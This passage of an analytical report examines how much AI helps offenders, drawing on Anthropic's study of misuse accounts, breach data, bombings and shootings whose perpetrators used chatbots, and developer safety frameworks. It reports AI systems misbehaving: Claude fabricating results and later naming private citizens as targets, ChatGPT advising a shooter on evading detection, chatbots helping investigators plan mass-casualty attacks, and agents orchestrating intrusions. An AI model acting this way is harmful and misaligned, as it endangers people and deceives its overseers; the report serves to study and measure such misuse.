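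The Chinese state group's espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100, with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, although several low-risk accounts used more techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's higher score to orchestration, because the group had built a system in which an agent carried out the steps and linked one stage to the next.

Someone who only counted AI-assisted stages would therefore misjudge many of these accounts, ranking an offender who used AI for a dozen kinds of preparation above one who used it to take over a network. Help with one very hard stage can matter more than help with four easy ones. A count also leaves out who carried the results from each stage to the next, the feature that set the espionage campaign apart.

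The evidence for these findings is limited. Investigators who judge impact will naturally score an account higher if it was active inside a victim's network, so part of the link between late-stage use and risk may come from how the score works. The evidence on orchestration is even weaker. ATT&CK has no code for it, so Guru and colleagues could not count it across the 832 accounts and rely mainly on one famous case.

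The results on skill can also be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled actors used AI for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does highly technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That may be so, but skilled actors also need less help from AI. The figures cover only the techniques for which people used Claude, so they don't show how many techniques either group had mastered.

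### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators got better at finding serious offenders or documenting their activity, the share would rise even if offenders behaved as before.

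The rise may also reflect how the score is calculated. A more capable model or a move from the chat window to Claude Code, which Anthropic released early in 2025, can increase an account's points for vulnerability even if the user's requests stay the same. But Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between users of different interfaces, so the move to Claude Code probably explains little of the rise.

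A change in the share above a cut-off can also look larger than the underlying change in scores. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about six points would raise the share from 33% to 56%.

The techniques themselves changed much less, and the median number used was 16 in both halves of the year. Searching for accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit a move towards live attacks, but they look too small to explain the whole rise in risk. It is reasonable to believe that misuse became more serious over the year, but how much more serious is unknown.

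Anthropic could narrow this down by rescoring a sample of accounts from both halves, with the dates hidden and the same amount of evidence for each. It could also compare only accounts caught by a detector that did not change between the halves.

### Comparison with breach data

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an earlier version of the same analysis, covering 793 actors over 11 months. The median was 15 techniques. This is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied the data.

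Verizon adds that fewer than 1% of the 793 actors, or at most seven, were rated high or critical risk. If the two studies' ratings are comparable, nearly all of the "medium or higher" group was rated medium, and the rise to 56% was mostly a move from low to medium.

Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques by counting how many known malicious programs already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program. Attackers were mainly using AI for well-known methods, which suggests that it saved them labour more than it gave them new kinds of attack. A beginner could still gain a great deal from help with a method that experts have used for years.

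Verizon's own records of more than 22,000 data breaches are the more useful comparison, because they come from police forces, insurers and incident investigators, among others. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but in the breach records its share of the ways into organisations had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful.

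That is some evidence against large uplift at this stage, but a steady share can hide growth in the number of breaches. If phishing breaches rose from 200 to 300 while all breaches rose from 1,000 to 1,500, phishing would account for 20% both times. Verizon also notes that its data exclude fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might help attackers more.

Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and it has become the most common way into breached organisations, at 31%. AI may have contributed to this, but attackers would have found more unfixed flaws even without it. The median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before, and the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

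The breach data end in October 2025, only a month or two into the second half of Anthropic's study, so they can't confirm or refute the rise in risk scores.

### What a provider can and cannot see

Anthropic acknowledged in its November 2025 account of the espionage campaign that it could see only the use of Claude. It thought the case probably reflected how people use other leading models too, which is plausible, but its own records could not establish this. Providers' data also omit offenders who run open models on their own computers and those who avoid detection. The offenders whom providers catch may therefore be more careless than average, or more ambitious, since a large operation leaves more traces.

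Providers often don't know what happens outside the model. Anthropic says that it can't see an influence operation once it goes live, and that it then depends on public sources and other companies. It matched some of Claude's output to material from Russian state media, including one Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had involved Claude. In other cases, the only figures come from the offenders. An election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views and likes for one official's account, which Anthropic could not verify.

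Attribution matters for uplift because the baseline depends on who the actor is. Anthropic has high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the 2025 espionage campaign. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team and a co-author of the study of 832 accounts, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and the targets suited China's security ministry. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

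Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted Washington to notice. There is no direct evidence for this, and the group may simply have wanted the best tool available. But if she is right, the campaign is weak evidence of how such groups use AI when they want to stay hidden.

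### Criticism of the November 2025 report

The espionage report drew criticism within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it.

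This answers the complaint that defenders got nothing, but it does not help outsiders check the report. Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it gives public indicators for many of its cases. Some cases also have outside support. For instance, Microsoft had already described the hotel wifi attacks in July, and journalists had described one surveillance company's product in 2023. Such corroboration makes it more likely that the events happened as described, but it is much weaker evidence of how far AI was responsible for them.

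Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, which the attackers could have done with standard tools, or how often people had to step in.

In an interview with CyberScoop, Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. He also said that people built the system that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. His estimate gives some indication of the baseline, but he did not explain how Anthropic had arrived at it or how many people were actually involved.

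The calculation should also include the time spent building the system. Suppose it took 1,000 hours to build and saved 50 hours per target. The group would break even at 20 targets and save 500 hours overall at 30, but an assessor who looked only at the attacks would report a saving of 1,500 hours. Building time matters less for later offenders because publicly available systems now do much of the same work, and Anthropic has since found criminals using them.

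Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see such reports, which advertise its models' abilities and its staff's vigilance. The November report also recommended that security teams adopt AI.

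A provider's motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't make its findings false. Anthropic has published things that are bad for its image. It reported that Claude had fabricated results during the espionage campaign. It also reported a later case in which Claude at first refused to help with a Chinese report on suppressing dissent, then produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

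Outsiders can seldom catch even simple errors in these reports. Anthropic originally wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original figure overstated the speed perhaps a thousandfold, and only someone with access to the logs could have known the right one.

### Speed, scale and depth

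In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tries to judge how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of each operation. This is more informative than a count of AI-assisted stages, and it covers gains that a success rate would miss. But Anthropic doesn't define the three terms precisely, and "depth" could mean better knowledge, deeper access to a victim's systems or more serious harm.

The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations in spring 2026 is a good test, because Anthropic gives unusually full figures for this case.

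| Measure | What Anthropic reports | What an estimate of uplift would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A campaign that ran for a month on stolen AI access keys | The time this person would have needed without AI |
| Scale | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | The number of organisations this person could otherwise have attacked |
| Depth | A previously unknown software flaw, and a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name | Whether this person could have found the flaw or built the search engine alone |

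The hacktivist got into at least a third of the targets and combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks. One person doing all this in a month is striking. The case supports a judgement that AI helped a great deal, but not an estimate of how much, because the right-hand column is blank for every measure.

The three measures also overlap. Suppose AI halves the time needed for a break-in, and the offender uses the spare time to attack twice as many organisations, doubling the harm. An investigator who multiplied the twofold gain in speed by the twofold gain in scale would wrongly report a fourfold uplift. The gain in speed adds further harm only if it has some other effect, such as letting the offender finish before defenders respond.

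The three measures also do not cover everything that contributes to harm. They do not obviously account for people who would never have attempted an attack without AI, or for a higher chance of success on each attempt.

Anthropic comes closest to a before-and-after comparison in a case from China. It says a unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. AI saved a lot of labour if the old teams produced about as much, but Anthropic gives no figures for the unit's earlier staff or output, and the new investigations may be shallower.

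Bans could provide a better comparison. After a provider bans an offender, investigators could check whether the attacks slow down, become cruder or stop. The provider can usually no longer observe the offender, so it would need records from victims or other companies. The offender might also switch to another model, as the Chinese user whom ChatGPT refused may have done. The comparison would then show only how much the provider's model helped beyond what other models offer, but the provider still needs to know this to decide how much to spend on catching offenders.

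## Violent attacks and extremist groups: evidence from courts, police and researchers

AI providers often cannot see what an offender does after they stop using the model. Police who investigate a violent attack usually know who the attacker was, what happened and who helped, and they can sometimes also read the attacker's chatbot conversations.

### Two bombings in the United States

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said police had "clear evidence" that ChatGPT had helped with the planning, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). The day before he rented the vehicle, Livelsberger asked ChatGPT how to obtain and use explosive materials, according to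 the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). He also asked about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Fortune (2025) lists "explosive targets" among his subjects, but this is poor evidence that he used ChatGPT to choose where to attack, because the phrase can also refer to a product sold for shooting practice.

McMahill told reporters, including MPR News (2025), that the use of AI was a "game-changer". He knew of no earlier US case in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. But Livelsberger was a Green Beret in the Army's special forces and probably knew more about explosives than most civilians. He could have used a search engine to check whether fireworks were legal. Fortune reported that the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. McMahill thought Livelsberger had planned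 something worse. Experts who spoke to the Review-Journal disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a reason for concern.

The baseline is clearer in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, which killed the bomber, Guy Bartkus. Bartkus had asked an AI chat application about explosives in January, according to the Australian newspaper Kyabram Free Press's account of a federal complaint. Three days later, a man named Daniel Park came to stay with him, for two weeks according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

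Park and Bartkus had met in online forums for people opposed to human procreation. Authorities allege that Park experimented with explosives in Bartkus's garage (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*). The Justice Department also says Park shipped or paid for large quantities of an explosive ingredient (*Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*). Investigators found handwritten notes on explosives at Park's home.

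If the allegations are true, Bartkus had an accomplice, Park, with materials and at least some knowledge. If the chatbot had refused, he could have asked Park the same questions three days later. The AI could not have supplied the chemicals, though it may have saved him time or given him ideas to test.

### Delhi and Tumbler Ridge

In November 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed 11 people. India's National Investigation Agency has since filed a 7,500-page chargesheet, which Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarises. The agency accuses Jasir Bilal Wani, the "in-house engineer" of an al-Qaeda offshoot, of using ChatGPT to research explosives and rockets, then obtaining parts and testing devices in forests.

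OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that this misuse "directly contributed" to the bombing, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Wani's research was about rockets, but the attackers used a car. Some of what he learned about explosives may have been useful for both, but the summary of the chargesheet doesn't establish this, and the chargesheet is the prosecution's case, not a court's finding. Wani also had a group's support and a place to test what he built, and testing would have shown him which of ChatGPT's answers worked.

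The most detailed evidence from 2026 concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, in which a teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people. AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) describes chat logs that appeared in a court filing in December. ChatGPT repeatedly engaged with her fantasies of mass violence. OpenAI closed her account for discussing gun violence eight months before the attack, but she continued with another one. She told ChatGPT why she had lost the first account, and it advised her on how to avoid detection.

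In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice add that OpenAI did not contact local police, although its safety team had recommended doing so. They also say that the attackers in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida may have used AI to plan their attacks.

A shooting requires less technical knowledge than a bombing, so information about weapons was probably not ChatGPT's most important contribution in Tumbler Ridge. The greater concern is that months of conversation may have encouraged the shooter or made an attack seem more realistic. That would affect whether someone attempts an attack at all, which most tests of AI misuse do not measure. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen, had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. In both cases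 the chatbot went along with violent ideas, but the conversations do not establish that the person would have given up those ideas if it had not.

### Several stages or a few questions?

None of these cases clearly shows AI helping throughout an attack. The questions investigators described in Las Vegas and Palm Springs were mostly about weapons and materials. Wani's alleged use in Delhi was more sustained but also about building weapons. Tumbler Ridge comes closest to compound misuse, since ChatGPT allegedly helped with both planning and avoiding detection. But the advice on detection followed a conversation about a closed account, so it may have been about avoiding OpenAI's monitoring rather than the police.

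Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a murder case unrelated to extremism. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to kill her husband and get away with it. If that is true, the plan covered at least two stages, the killing and avoiding punishment, but the plan alone is not evidence that AI helped her carry out either one.

The attackers in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi had to do the physical work themselves or with accomplices, and decide which of the chatbot's answers to trust. In the extortion and espionage cases, by contrast, AI agents carried out much of the work and passed results from one stage to the next.

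AI also can't help as much with simple attacks, because they have few stages and each is already likely to succeed. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 22 completed terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025. Lone attackers carried out 12 of them, nine with a knife or other blade. AI could make a larger difference to bombings, which have more stages that can fail.

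### What extremist groups already do with AI

Europol, the EU's police agency, saw extremists of several ideologies use AI in 2025, mainly for propaganda. They made images, audio and videos, and used chatbots to recruit people and keep them engaged online. Much of the output was hateful but legal. Jihadists gradually increased their use of AI for propaganda. Far-left and anarchist groups disagreed about whether to use AI at all, though some probably used it.

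Europol reports only that extremists used AI for "preliminary research" for attacks, and that it gave the far right new ways to gather information for planning. Europol does not say how many of the year's 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks involved AI. Jihadists continued to discuss complex attacks, but a lack of experience or suitable contacts held them back. A chatbot might supply some of the missing knowledge, but it could not supply a trusted contact who can get weapons.

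Evidence of AI use is weakest for fundraising. In its discussion of terrorist finance, Europol describes donations, crowdfunding, fraud, cash couriers and cryptocurrencies, but does not mention AI. Fundraising also matters less to lone attackers, because simple attacks cost little.

There is some evidence of heavier use outside Europe. Researchers at the University of Cambridge interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, reports that militants used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics. According to the interviews, jihadist groups also gave regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. These accounts are the best evidence that a group, and not just an individual, has used AI for several purposes. But interviewees may exaggerate or misremember, and the explosives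 could also have improved through practice. The Decoder quotes one of the researchers describing Boko Haram's use of AI as still "conventional".

Researchers also disagree about how quickly extremists are adopting AI. In September 2025, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) called adoption relatively slow and found that groups mainly used AI to improve what they already did. Three months later, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) described a sharp rise in the use of AI for plots. Both could be right if use rose quickly from a low level, or if a few individuals adopted AI before most organisations did.

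ICCT has identified at least 11 extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Any such count depends on which cases researchers include, and a plot could be counted even if the attacker asked a chatbot one question and ignored the answer.

The number of cases will also grow as chatbots become more popular, even if they give attackers no uplift. Most attackers presumably used search engines by the 2010s, but that alone doesn't show that search engines caused more attacks.

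The total number of attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while arrests rose from 449 to 486. The fall is weak evidence against a large effect from AI, because police may have stopped more people earlier. Europol warns against judging the threat by these figures alone.

### Forecasts and tests

In a 2025 report, Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, set out seven categories of potential harm from generative AI. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, compared these categories with real examples, including propaganda. The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but a harm's inclusion is not evidence that it has occurred.

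*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If each operation does leave a group slightly better prepared for the next, a study of single attacks would miss these small gains.

Tests of chatbots give more alarming results. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use. The German broadcaster DW reports that 32% of the responses contained "genuinely usable" information, which some accounts have misreported as a third of the models being helpful. Each prompt was a single request, so the test doesn't show whether any model would help someone all the way from the first idea to the attack.

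American federal investigators posed as ordinary users who were planning an attack. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok helped them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This is good evidence that safeguards can fail in a conversation about planning. But nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the investigators did not learn whether the help would have worked or added anything to what a web search provides.

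### What chat logs add

A chat log contains the attacker's questions and the model's answers, in order. Investigators can compare it with purchases, travel and messages to accomplices, most of which an AI provider never sees. In the Palm Springs case, they learned this way that Bartkus had consulted AI just before Park's visit. Investigators also know how the attack ended and can find out about the attacker's training, so they can judge what the attacker could have done without AI better than a provider that knows little about the account's owner.

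But a chat log records only what happened with AI. To estimate what would have happened without it, investigators could check whether the attacker's earlier searches or notes already contained the same information. Europol reports that attackers still use online manuals, and that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen published guides for lone attackers in 2025. If an attacker had already saved such a guide, a chatbot that repeated its contents probably added little. It is more plausible that the chatbot helped if the attacker failed several times and then succeeded soon after it corrected a mistake.

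Even then, the attacker might have found the mistake alone, asked someone else, chosen a simpler weapon or given up. Investigators can judge which of these was most likely, but they can't observe what would have happened.

The excerpts may also reflect the interests of whoever selected them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the excerpts come from a lawsuit over ChatGPT's role in the attack, and the plaintiffs have good reason to quote the worst exchanges. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the filing. Police may also emphasise a new technology while the cause of an attack is still unclear. Readers could see from the full log how often ChatGPT refused, discouraged violence or gave useless answers, but publishing it could spread dangerous information.

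### The plots that are missing

Researchers know most about attacks that happened, because courts, journalists and victims' families all want an explanation. They often learn less about foiled attacks, of which Europol counted 20 in the EU in 2025. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he may have used AI to plan it. ICCT notes that the details of the case are still secret.

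Undetected plots are missing from this evidence. Some people may have abandoned a plan because a chatbot refused to help or misled them, and others may still be preparing.

These gaps can hide uplift. Suppose that 10 of every 100 plots succeed without AI. With AI, police stop 40 early because the plotters left incriminating chats, and 15% of the other 60 succeed, for a total of nine successful attacks instead of ten. Someone who counted only successful attacks would conclude that AI made little difference, even though it raised the success rate from 10% to 15% among the plots that police didn't stop early.

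The assumption about early detection is realistic. In September 2025, online searches for how to make explosives led Belgian police to two young men who wanted to attack a prominent public figure. Questions to a chatbot could expose a plot in the same way if the provider notices them and tells the police. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer would leave no such record with a provider.

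## Safety thresholds set by domain, and how to assess a whole campaign

Court records, account data and providers' reports all describe misuse after it has happened. Before releasing a model, AI developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, which they set one harm domain at a time. A model that helps moderately at every stage of a campaign might therefore not reach any threshold.

### Which harms have thresholds

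Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage important institutions and AI that automates the work of large research teams. None covers hacking, fraud or propaganda, because Anthropic reserves the policy for catastrophes such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic assesses cyber offence in a separate framework, written to comply with a California law, SB 53.

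OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet these criteria.

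In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for Californian and European regulators, but kept the older one as its foundation. The new framework has a lower threshold, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations, but OpenAI has not worked out risk levels for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing before release.

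Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a manipulation threshold, which the company calls exploratory. It applies to a model that can change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model", with severe harm as the likely result. The threshold fits the AI agent that impersonated an Iranian activist better than the radio scripts in Bangui, because the radio listeners never interacted with a model.

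Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They must also look for other risks and could add fraud, which the Code does not specify.

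California's law comes closer to covering fraud in one respect. *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that the law covers AI systems that commit extortion or theft autonomously. The law may not apply when an extortionist directs a model through each stage.

| Framework | Misuse it covers | Fraud | Propaganda | Closest provision on combined effects |
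|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological weapons | No | No | An overall risk assessment in regular reports |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber | No | No | Hacking ability combined with long-range autonomy |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | No | Yes, without risk levels | Overall judgement of the evidence for each threshold |
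| Google DeepMind's framework | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | No | Only through interaction with the model | Evaluation of general abilities such as tool use |
| EU Code | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | Not specified | Under manipulation | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |

### Do any of them cover combined effects?

None of the company frameworks has a threshold for help that adds up across domains. Anthropic promises that each of its regular risk reports will "provide an overall risk assessment", but does not explain how it will combine the separate risks.

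OpenAI names one combination of capabilities, skill at hacking and the ability to act for a long time without direction, that might let a model get past the safeguards OpenAI uses to control it. The definition of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", so the combination covers both deception and intrusion. But it describes a model that no human directs, whereas people chose the goals in all the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

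Google DeepMind derives its thresholds from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, and it could treat a whole campaign as one of those paths. However, it considers a model acceptable if it falls below every threshold, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm. This reasoning fails if a model makes several small contributions that together amount to a substantial one.

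The Code calls for risk scenarios "for each identified systemic risk". METR's sample framework for companies that follow the Code, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), also includes a judgement of the overall systemic risk. That gives assessors a reason to consider how risks interact, but a company could still reach the overall judgement by assessing four risks separately and finding each acceptable.

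Companies already consider several stages of misuse together within a single domain. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and its "High" cyber threshold includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons also covers everything from design to deployment. The gap in coverage is therefore mostly in campaigns that cross domains and in harms too small to count as catastrophic.

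### How a model can stay below every threshold

Some stages fall outside the tested domains. Sorting stolen files, reading a company's accounts and translating a conversation are ordinary office work, so a model could get much better at all three without scoring higher on a test of hacking or virology. Modest gains at tested stages can also multiply, as in the five-stage example, where a 1.2-fold gain at each stage made the campaign 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

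Harm spread over many victims can also stay below severity thresholds. If AI enabled 5,000 offenders to each take an extra $100,000 a year, the total would be $500 million a year. No single incident would come near $1 billion, and the total would be far below OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

Comparing models across companies can also hide uplift. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with weak safeguards are already public. If an offender used a different company's model at each stage, each company might correctly conclude that its own model was replaceable, even though the offender could not have run the campaign without AI.

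Offenders also don't need the most capable models. The misuse that Anthropic described in September involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved its more capable Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards on those models may partly explain this, but the weaker models were enough for campaigns against dozens of organisations.

### The case for separate thresholds

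A threshold is useful because it forces a decision. In August, OpenAI concluded from its evaluations of a model called Astra that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of its two levels. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI could more easily have put off a vaguer duty to consider total harm.

Separate domains also let specialists write the tests. A high threshold helps the most severe harms get attention in proportion to their size, which is the reason OpenAI gives for setting its threshold where it does. A company that had to investigate every way a model could help with a small fraud might have less time to work on pandemic risks.

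A single threshold for combined help would also be very hard to set. A model that writes, codes and translates better is more useful for most stages of most campaigns, and for most legitimate jobs. Every useful model would cross a low threshold, and deciding whether a model had crossed a high one would depend on judgements that outsiders could hardly check.

The propaganda cases also give some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring. The bottleneck in those cases was usually finding an audience, and a test of how well a model writes posts would not have shown that.

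These are good reasons to keep domain thresholds for release decisions, but weaker reasons to ignore whole campaigns when deciding which accounts to investigate, which stages to guard and what to test next. A campaign assessment can inform those decisions without producing a pass or a fail.

### Starting from the actor

In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the offender they have in mind before testing a model, by setting a level for each of six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that researchers in medicine and economics write before a trial, which make it harder to reinterpret the question once the results are in.

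Zhang considers this most urgent for open-weight models. A company can update filters, watch for misuse and cut off access when it hosts a model itself, but not when people have downloaded copies, so it has to anticipate offenders before release. Open models are also catching up with closed ones, which raises the stakes. In August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

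For compound misuse, the main benefit would be consistency. If testers in two domains used the same profile, an assessor could at least combine their results without mixing a beginner at hacking with an expert at fraud.

The proposal would need some changes for this purpose. Zhang covers only CBRN weapons and cyber offence. An actor may know a lot about one domain and nothing about another, so a campaign that crosses domains needs a separate entry for each. The six attributes also leave out the actor's goal, which determines what stages the campaign needs and what counts as success. A profile can also change during a campaign, for example when an offender steals access to an AI model and no longer has to pay for it.

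### A procedure for assessing a campaign

The following steps are a new synthesis of existing methods, not an established standard.

1. Define the actor and the goal.
2. List the stages, including those outside any tested domain.
3. Set a baseline for each stage.
4. Grade the evidence that AI helped at each stage.
5. Find the bottleneck.
6. Test the links between stages.
7. Estimate a range for the uplift.
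8. State what evidence would change the estimate.

Anthropic gives enough detail to try this on GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026.

**Actor and goal.** Anthropic describes one person who ran AI agents for a month on stolen access keys. The description covers organisation, part of the infrastructure and roughly the time spent, but not the person's money, training or earlier attacks. The person's tools are poor evidence of skill because Claude helped build some of them.

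The hacktivist's goal is also an inference. The hacktivist published a service for searching by name for people affiliated with a political movement, so the goal was probably to expose them. If the goal was disruption, each break-in would count as a success in itself.

**Stages, baselines and evidence.** The table uses four grades of evidence. "Measured" means someone compared the work with and without AI, "observed" means the provider saw AI doing the work, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgement from other facts. All other entries are "unknown".

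| Stage | Reported result | Evidence that AI helped | Baseline without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access to AI | A month of use on stolen keys | Unknown | Unknown |
| Surveying targets | 42 tracked targets | Observed: AI agents did reconnaissance | Unknown |
| Getting in | Internal access to at least 14 targets | Observed: Claude helped develop an attack on a new flaw | Unknown |
| Taking data | An estimated 12–26 gigabytes | Observed in one large theft | Inferred: ordinary software could have done much of that theft |
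| Building the search service | A working service with tens of millions of rows | Observed: Claude helped with the software | Unknown |
| Publishing | Hidden websites for the service and stolen files | Unknown | Inferred: probably possible |
| Harm to the people listed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An assessor can fill in most of the results column and about half of the column on AI's help. The baseline column is nearly empty, and no entry reaches "measured". Collecting more examples of what Claude did would not fix this.

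**The bottleneck.** The hacktivist entered at least a third of the targets, so getting in was evidently not close to impossible. The newly discovered flaw worked against at least four websites. However, Anthropic does not say how the hacktivist got into every organisation, so it is unclear how many of the break-ins depended on that discovery.

The number of break-ins may not be the best guide anyway. To expose a movement's supporters, the hacktivist needed data that linked names to political views. AI agents collected about 140,000 records that included political opinions through a search function that a single platform for managing political campaigns had left exposed to the internet. Ordinary software can also do this kind of repeated searching. That theft may have mattered more than most of the other break-ins, although stolen lists of party members and donors could have served a similar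 purpose.

If so, the hardest stage may have been the engineering. The hacktivist had to clean up data from many sources, match records that belonged to the same person, and make everything searchable. A professional developer could do this without AI, but someone who only knew how to break into websites might not have managed it. Which stage was the bottleneck therefore depends on the hacktivist's skills, which are unknown.

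The best-documented link is between the thefts and the search service, which combined stolen political records with older leaks of health identifiers and justice data. Other links are weaker. The hacktivist intercepted login details and used a hacked media site to look for its editors' accounts, but Anthropic does not report that either gave access to another system.

Nobody has reported how accurately the service matched people. If it matched 140,000 records and got 5% wrong, it could have attributed someone else's politics to 7,000 people. Researchers could test this step safely by giving developers invented records with known matches and randomly assigning which developers may use AI.

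The hacktivist needed suitable data and the ability to build the service. An assessor might judge that, without AI, the hacktivist had a 30–90% chance of getting the data and, if they got it, a 20–80% chance of building the service. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives a 6–72% chance that the service would have existed anyway. These inputs are guesses for illustration, and the range is wide because people outside the case know so little about the hacktivist.

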